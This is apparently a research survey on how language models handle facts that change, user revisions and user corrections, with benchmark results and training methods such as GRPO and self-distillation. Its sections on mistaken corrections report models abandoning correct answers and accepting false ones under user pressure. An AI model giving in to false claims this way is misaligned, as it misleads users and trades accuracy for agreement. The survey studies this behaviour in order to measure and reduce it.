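When a fact had really changed, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that time might have passed. They almost never did so for fixed facts, but these remarks rarely affected their answers. Asking them to consider whether the fact could change produced more such remarks but didn't improve accuracy. Smaller models usually failed to notice the conflict, while larger ones noticed it but didn't act on their own judgement.

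Earlier studies disagree about which facts a prompt can override most easily. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises research with a dataset called DynamicQA. In that research, models resisted new information more when a fact changes often than when it never changes, although they should resist it less. Another study, MuLan, came to the opposite conclusion. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, point out that the two studies used different measures. DynamicQA measured how far the prompt shifted the probabilities of possible answers, and MuLan counted how often the answer changed.

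In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), all five models resisted contradictory text more strongly when the fact was famous, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. This resistance helps models reject false claims about films, but some famous facts do change, such as who holds a high office.

The paper also argues that the task determines which source the model should follow. Someone who asks what a document says about a player's birthplace wants the document's answer, even if it is wrong. Tests that don't make the task clear may therefore count a reasonable answer as an error.

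### When the user is asking about the past

New information can also mislead a model when the user wants an old value. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) tested this with ChronoScope, a collection of 1.47 million short question sequences. In one example, the user asks who was the British prime minister in 2012, and then "Who was the deputy prime minister at that time?" The answer is Nick Clegg, regardless of who has the job now. In many other sequences, the later question doesn't mention time, and the model has to carry the year over from the earlier question.

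The experimenters varied what the model could see of the earlier conversation. The "present-day" columns show how often the models gave today's answer to questions whose historical answer is different.

| What the model sees | GPT-4: last answer right | GPT-4: present-day answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash: last answer right | Gemini 2.5 Flash: present-day answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions with the correct answers | 51.6% | 16.3% | 44.6% | 19.7% |
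| Earlier questions with its own answers | 35.3% | 21.5% | 26.4% | 25.4% |
| Only the current question | 16.4% | 29.2% | 11.7% | 32.8% |

The last row is a baseline in which the model isn't given the earlier questions. A question without a date is normally about the present, so nothing in the model's input indicates that the user means 2012.

Atri and colleagues call drift toward the present the dominant error, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. Even with correct earlier answers in its context, GPT-4 got almost half of the final questions wrong, but it gave the present-day answer to only 16% of the questions where that was possible. Some of the other errors probably concern obscure facts that the models had never learned.

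The models' own mistakes made the problem worse. When the context contained GPT-4's own earlier answers, its accuracy on the last question fell from 35% in sequences of two questions to 12% in sequences of five. When the context contained the correct answers instead, accuracy stayed at 52% to 53%. Earlier replies do similar harm in programming and maths conversations.

These models are fairly old, and the results for several smaller open models are unreliable because their published averages are lower than their scores at every sequence length.

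### Withdrawing a conclusion

A new statement can also undermine a conclusion without contradicting anything the user said. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, tested this with a dataset called Belief-R, which uses a type of puzzle from psychology. The model first reads that if a student has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further statements:

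| New statement | Expected conclusion |
|---|---|
| If the library stays open, she will study late in the library | She may or may not study late |
| If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library | She will study late |

The first statement suggests that the library might be closed, while the second only adds another reason to study. Models with more than about 6 billion parameters usually drew the initial conclusion correctly but had trouble deciding whether to keep it. Those that were better at withdrawing conclusions were generally worse at keeping them. The best of about 30 models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, averaged around 50% across the two kinds of case. Asking the larger models to reason step by step hardly helped.

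A model that never withdrew a conclusion would also average 50%, since it would be marked right whenever the expected answer was to keep the conclusion and wrong whenever it was to withdraw it. Its answers would be defensible, because the question is what "necessarily" follows, and in strict logic an added premise never cancels a valid conclusion. The expected answers reflect how most people read the sentence about the library, and the researchers kept only puzzles on which at least four of five annotators agreed. Belief-R is therefore a better test of whether models share people's everyday assumptions than of whether they can reason logically.

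### Yielding to mistaken corrections

A model that always accepts the latest statement will also accept the user's mistakes. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested how five models respond when a user challenges their answer to a maths problem. The user wrote "Are you sure?", asked whether the model's specific answer was correct, or suggested a wrong answer with "Shouldn't it be 36?"

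The table covers 2,511 solvable problems. Ranges show differences between the three challenges.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B | 95% | 57–69% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 almost never abandoned a right answer, but they also rarely corrected a wrong one. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers but abandoned about a third or more of its right ones. Because 95% of its initial answers were right, it lost far more right answers than it gained. Claude corrected a slightly larger share of its mistakes than GPT-4o did, but it made only about 50 initially, so the percentages are imprecise.

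The results for a fifth model, Mistral 7B, depended heavily on the user's wording. It kept 92% of its right answers when the user asked about the particular answer, but only 63% when the user suggested 36.

Claude was much easier to mislead when a problem had no solution, such as one about rows that each contain −6 crayons. After the user suggested the answer 36, Claude gave that answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. It could presumably check its answers to solvable problems by recalculating, but the unsolvable ones had no correct number to return to. The suggestion had almost no effect on GPT-4o.

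Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed models harder on general facts. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in two wordings. The user then contradicted the answer, confidently asserted a false one, insisted on it and finally appealed to an authority. If the model accepted the false answer at any stage, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the question again, once in the same conversation and once in a new one.

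| Model | Questions answered correctly at first | Accepted the false answer | Right again in the same conversation | Right again in a new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 96% | 8% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 174 | 52% | 83% | 91% |

Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B both accepted the error most of the time, but the last two columns show a difference that a count of accepted errors would miss. Qwen nearly always returned to the right answer, while Llama usually kept the false one for as long as the conversation remained in its context.

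The wording of the repeated question also differed between the two columns, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on 46 of Llama's errors. With an identical final question, Llama was right 16 times after the full conversation and 42 times after a neutral one. Llama could still give the right answer, but the full conversation made it less likely to.

These are small models, compressed to about 4 bits per weight, and the acceptance rates depend on the script. In the three models the researchers compared, twelve other ways of applying pressure in a single message had acceptance rates that were, on average, 13 to 29 points lower than those for the researchers' own single-message version. Larger models seem to recover well. In six of them, including versions of Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, 79 of 87 accepted errors disappeared when the user asked again in the same conversation.

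### The cost of a fixed policy

Suppose that a share $q$ of users' corrections are right, and that the model's original answer was wrong in those cases and right in the others. If the model accepts right corrections with probability $a$ and mistaken ones with probability $f$, the share of correct answers afterwards is

$$qa+(1-q)(1-f)$$

If a share $q$ of corrections are right, a model that accepts every correction is right $q$ of the time, and one that rejects every correction is right $1-q$ of the time. If users are right about their own meetings 99% of the time, a model that accepts all their corrections about meetings is also right 99% of the time. In the maths test, where 36 was always wrong, rejecting every suggestion of 36 would have been best. When half of the corrections are right, both policies score 50%, while a model that accepts 90% of right corrections and 20% of mistaken ones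 scores 85%.

Making a model less likely to change its answers tends to lower both $a$ and $f$, so it helps with some users and hurts with others. Dutta and colleagues got bad results from a safeguard that reacted whenever Qwen 3.5 4B or Llama 3.2 3B changed an answer. The safeguard had the model answer the original question twice more without seeing the conversation, then returned that answer if the two agreed and no answer otherwise.

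This reduced the number of persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. On a separate set of 200 genuine corrections, correct answers fell from 163 to none, because the fresh attempts could not use anything the user had said. A similar safeguard would be useless for a meeting moved to Thursday, since only the conversation contains the new day.

### Evidence for telling them apart

To do better than a fixed policy, a model needs evidence that separates right corrections from mistaken ones. It can first consider who is in a position to know. A user's statement about their own plans or preferences is usually better evidence than anything the model learned in training. For public facts, the model can consider whether the fact is likely to have changed since its training ended. Wallat and colleagues found this cue in models' reasoning but seldom in their answers. In maths, the model can redo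 the calculation.

If the user also supplies a source, the model should check that it supports the claim. Dutta and colleagues tested this on 115 cases in which three small models had already accepted a false answer. The user made a new claim, either alone or with a verified passage that contained the correct answer. The table shows how many responses contained the correct answer.

| The user's new claim | Claim alone | Claim with the passage |
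|---|---|---|
| True | 110 of 115 | 114 of 115 |
| False | 7 of 115 | 33 of 115 |

When the claim was false, the passage contradicted it, but the models gave the correct answer in fewer than a third of cases. They mostly followed the user's claim and gave the passage little weight. The researchers chose these cases because the models had given in before, so the models would probably do better on a random set of questions. Even so, asking users for a source won't help much if the model doesn't compare the source with the claim.

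Repetition, by contrast, is weak evidence, because a mistaken user can insist as firmly as one who is right. It still influenced some models. Qwen 3.5 4B accepted false answers 27 percentage points more often when the same challenges were spread over several messages than when they all came in the final message. The difference was smaller in Llama 3.2 3B and absent in DeepSeek-R1 8B, and neither result was statistically significant.

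Models can be much less likely to repeat a false claim when the conversation presents it as unverified. In another experiment, Dutta and colleagues rewrote 167 conversations with Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B so that the false answer appeared only as an unverified quotation. The models then repeated it in 13 cases, compared with 70 when the user and the assistant had both stated it as fact. The rewriting both removed the assistant's agreement and added a warning, so it isn't clear which helped more. An assistant that can't verify a correction could avoid restating it as fact, for example by replying "You say the office has moved to Leeds, but the website still gives Bradford", and asking which address to use.

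## Training models to follow the current version

Redirecting a model's attention or correcting its database queries can make it use outdated values less often, but both methods need a separate program to work out which value is current. Training could teach the model to do this itself. Researchers have tried such training mostly on small open models. It usually improves how the models handle conversations in general, but helps less when the user changes something.

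### What ordinary training may leave out

After learning to predict text, a chat model goes through post-training, where it learns to give replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. Tack and colleagues cautiously conjecture that training mostly teaches models to use whatever is in their context, whereas a revision requires them to disregard part of it. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec argue instead that post-training rewards the next reply, which encourages a model to answer before it has all the details. To test either idea, researchers would have to train the same model on different mixtures of conversations and compare the results.

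*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on single-message tasks become good at solving problems but poor at revising their answers. When one such model failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer each time in nearly 70% of cases. This evidence is indirect, because revising one's own answer is a different skill from accepting a new fact from the user.

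In an experiment closer to the question, Varshney and Yadav trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow requirements, such as a word limit, that arrived in a single message. In conversations where the user later changed the requirements, the trained model met 85% of the current ones, up from 80% before training. But it also followed 16.4% of the withdrawn ones, up from 13.0%. The second increase could be due to chance, although it also appeared in another set of conversations. Training a model to follow requirements may therefore make it less likely to drop them when the user withdraws them.

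Training on longer conversations isn't enough by itself. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one trained on maths problems in a single message and the other over several turns with simple feedback. They did about equally well over eight turns, but the multi-turn version did worse on single messages. The content of the training conversations probably matters more than the number of turns.

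### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. Two trials on changing facts and requests used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each score $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

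$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words in the other answers less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

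Patel used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 artificial conversations. In one of them, the user says they have settled in Chicago, talks about other things in the next two sessions, and then mentions having moved to Atlanta. As in Patel's test of larger models, the model has to name the user's current city from its own short notes.

The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped automatically at step 175 because almost every group contained only correct answers. Patel tested the model on the 78 knowledge-update questions in LongMemEval, which it had not seen in training. Accuracy rose from 9.0% to 16.7%.

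| Training step | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7 of 78 |
| 50 | 7 |
| 100 | 7 |
| 150 | 10 |
| 175 | 13 |

Patel takes the steady rise after step 100 as a sign of real learning. The rise is weak evidence, since there was only one training run and the total gain was six questions. The trained model still scored far below GPT-4.1 mini, which got 57.7% under the same scoring.

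The reward also did not single out outdated values. Patel's software can subtract points for them, but the reported run did not use this penalty, so the model was penalized no more for giving the old value, "Chicago," than for making up a city. The model may have learned to keep better notes in general. Testing it on facts that never changed would help show whether it had learned anything specific to updates.

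Tack and colleagues ran a similar trial with Qwen3-4B, using maths conversations with the same three kinds of change as their main experiment. They rewarded only the final answer. In fewer than 50 training steps, accuracy in these conversations rose from 64% to 76%, while accuracy on single-message problems rose from 94% to 95%. This still left a large gap of 19 points, though 50 steps is a very short training run. The result doesn't separate the three kinds of change. Revisions did little harm to the larger models, so much of the improvement may have come from handling task switches better.

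In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that also suits corrections. In one of their two settings, the user starts with a complete request that contains wrong values, then corrects them one at a time. They point out that teaching a model to wait for missing details can't solve this. The first message appears complete, so the model will answer it and later have to abandon that answer.

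Their method combines a score for correctness with a second reward, which depends on how likely the original model would find the same answer after reading the complete, corrected task in one message:

$$R_s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|m|}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(m_t\mid i^{\mathrm{full}},m_{<t}\right)\right)^{1/|m|}$$

Here $m$ is the answer, $i^{\mathrm{full}}$ is the complete task and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. The formula gives the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An answer that still relies on an uncorrected value should contain some tokens to which the original model assigns low probability, which lowers the reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning and that training on maths also improved results on code.

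### The model as its own teacher

GRPO gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show where in the answer a mistake occurred. *Self-distillation* gives feedback on every token. It uses two copies of the same model: a teacher that is given a clean version of the task and a student that is given the conversation. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. The teacher doesn't need to be a stronger model because most models do better when the whole task is in one message.

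In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec first fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant waiting for missing details or asking for them. They then applied self-distillation to the final answer, with a teacher that read all the details as a list. The table gives accuracy on maths problems.

| Model | List in one message, before training | Conversation, before | Conversation, after | List in one message, after |
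|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 88.0% |

After training, the models did nearly as well in conversation as they had originally done with the list, but the smallest model became less accurate on single messages. Instructing the untrained models to wait helped OLMo and Phi-4 a little and made the other three worse.

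The student also does better when it learns from conversations containing its own replies. Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.6% after the fine-tuning alone, 60.0% when the self-distillation used prewritten replies for the earlier turns, and 71.7% when the model wrote those replies itself.

None of the training conversations contained a revision, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec ran a small test on conversations that did. The simulated user first gave a wrong value, such as a price of $250 for a pair of shoes, and later corrected it to $320. Clear corrections did little harm to the trained Llama 3.1 8B, which got 69.5% right on 20 problems with ten conversations each, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes. They didn't run this test on the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the training helped with corrections.

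*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the damage that a model's own earlier replies can do. A teacher model reads the user's messages without those replies, and the student model learns from it both during the conversation and at the end, when the teacher also reads the complete task. Averaged across maths, function calls, database queries and programming, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in conversation rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, compared with 53.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 55.2% with GRPO and 57.6% with the method from *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. With MAIGO, its accuracy on single-message tasks fell from 79.3% to 78.6%.

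More than half of MAIGO's improvement came from function calls, where accuracy rose from 17.8% to 46.8%. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the earlier replies from the untrained model's recorded conversations and had it answer again, its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on function calls and from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths. Deleting replies is therefore a strong alternative on these tasks, and it needs no training. However, training allows the replies to stay in the context, so the user can still refer to them.

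### Choosing what the teacher reads

Neither method can be applied unchanged when users revise facts. If a user moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, the list in *Found in Conversation* would contain both days, and so would the user messages that MAIGO's teacher reads. The teacher would then have to choose between the two days, just as the student does. Chen and colleagues, who created the Intent-Eval benchmark, solved this with Intent-OPSD, in which the teacher reads only the version of the task that the user has settled on. OPSD stands for on-policy self-distillation, in which the student learns from answers it has written itself.

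| What happens in the student's conversation | What the teacher reads |
|---|---|
| The user changes nothing | The original task |
| The user asks for clarification | The original task |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | The original task |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | The revised task |

For each kind of conversation $v$, the student writes a final answer $\hat y_v$. At every position $t$, both copies read the answer so far and assign probabilities to the next token. The loss is the average difference between the student's probabilities $p^S$ and the teacher's $p^T$:

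$$\mathcal{L}_v=\frac{1}{|\hat y_v|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y_v|}\mathrm{JS}\left(p^S_{v,t},\,p^T_{v,t}\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)},\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Suppose the user has reduced an order from four bags to two, and the student is about to write the number of bags. It gives "4" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 40%. The teacher has read only about two bags, so it gives "4" 5% and "2" 95%. The divergence between them is about 0.19, on a scale from 0 for identical probabilities to 0.69 for complete disagreement. Training changes the student to reduce this divergence while the teacher stays frozen. If the user had rejected the change, the teacher would have read about four bags, and training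 would have pushed the student toward "4".

The total loss gives the four kinds of conversation equal weight. Chen and colleagues trained on a task only if the untrained model could solve both its original and its revised version in a single message, since otherwise the teacher would be unreliable. This left between 201 and 455 training tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task.

### Results after acceptance and rejection

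Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of Intent-Eval's four task types. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models to imitate the teacher's correct answers in the same conversations.

| Conversation | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Clarification | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
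| Accepted change | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
| Rejected change | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Average | 40.3% | 47.4% | 51.1% |

On average, Intent-OPSD scored 10.81 points higher than the untrained models and 3.73 points higher than supervised fine-tuning. It had a clear advantage over fine-tuning after accepted changes but none after rejected ones. When the user rejected four proposals in a row, the fine-tuned models scored 38.6%, compared with 35.2% for Intent-OPSD and 26.8% for the untrained models.

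The largest gain, 13.3 points, came in conversations where the user changed nothing. After a rejected proposal, the gain was 7.1 points. The untrained models scored 14.6 points lower after a rejected proposal than in an uninterrupted conversation, and the trained models scored 20.9 points lower. The training thus made the models better at conversation overall but no less sensitive to a rejected proposal.

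Learning the answer format probably accounts for some of the improvement. Half of the average gain came from the actions tasks, which require a strict format. In maths, where format matters less, accuracy rose by 11.7 points in uninterrupted conversations, 7.3 after accepted changes and only 1.7 after rejected ones.

Qwen3-8B's maths accuracy after a rejection fell from 37.86% to 23.30%, or from 39 correct answers out of 103 to 24. After an acceptance, its correct answers rose from 56 to 66. The model may have become more likely to use a proposed number whether or not the user accepted it, although three quarters of its training conversations had the original task as their target. Qwen2.5-7B's function-call score after a rejection also fell, from 38.5% to 31.7%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 51.9%.

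### Training against withdrawn requirements

Varshney and Yadav got better results by showing the model the mistake it should avoid. Their Llama 3.1 8B still followed withdrawn requirements after supervised training, so they added preference training, which uses pairs of replies and makes the model more likely to write the better one. In most pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn requirement, and the better one met every current requirement and no withdrawn ones. The model wrote all of these replies, and a program checked them.

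| Stage | Withdrawn requirements followed, familiar kinds | Withdrawn requirements followed, including new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| After supervised training | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| After preference training | 4.2% | 9.4% |

The last column comes from conversations in which 6 of the 18 kinds of requirement had not appeared in training. The benefit only partly carried over to those six.

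Two controls suggest that the improvement depended on the choice of pairs. Training on pairs that concerned only current requirements made the model follow withdrawn requirements more often, and training on pairs with shuffled labels had no effect. However, the full training made the model worse on some other tests of instruction following. Mixing its weights with those of the original model restored its performance on those tests but reduced the improvement on withdrawn requirements.

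Reminding the untrained model of the changes did not work as well as training. When Varshney and Yadav gave it an accurate list that included the withdrawn requirements under a "do not follow" heading, it followed 38.0% of those withdrawn requirements. When the list contained only the current requirements, it followed 14.8% of the withdrawn ones.

### Users who are always right

In most of these experiments, the user's latest statement is correct. The user in Patel's conversations really has moved to Atlanta, and each revision in Tack and colleagues' trial restores the true value. A model that accepted every correction would lose no reward, so the training doesn't teach it to resist mistaken ones.

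*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats accepting a good correction and giving in to a mistaken one as uses of the same ability. Training that makes a model more responsive to users could therefore make it better at handling revisions but also easier to mislead. Intent-OPSD includes rejected proposals, but its users are never wrong about what they want. None of these trials measured how the trained models respond to a user who insists on a false answer.

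Training could also cause the opposite problem, making models too reluctant to change their answers. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on reasoning problems in which some of the evidence is withdrawn. Their accuracy rose substantially on problems of the same kind. On three other sets of problems, it rose by 2 to 6 points when the right answer stayed the same, but less consistently when the answer had to change. The models may partly have learned to stick to their answers. A better test would mix valid and mistaken corrections, rejected proposals and questions about earlier versions of a fact, so that a model couldn't score well by always changing its answer or always keeping it.

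Most of the tests also resemble the training data. Tack and colleagues used the same procedure to build both sets of conversations, and Intent-OPSD's test tasks follow the same four patterns as its training tasks. Patel instead trained on artificial conversations and tested on a separate benchmark, but the final accuracy was only 16.7%. Intent-OPSD is also harder to apply to real conversations, because somebody has to work out which requirements are in effect before giving them to the teacher. Chen and colleagues suggest extracting these requirements from the dialogue and having people review the doubtful cases.

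Large AI companies have published little evidence on whether such training works at scale. Tencent took part in the research on Intent-OPSD and MAIGO, but both studies trained small open models. Patel says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not released the methods behind their assistants' memory, or benchmarks for testing it. Recent commercial models handle simple revisions well, but it isn't publicly known whether they learned this from conversations with revisions or from more general training.
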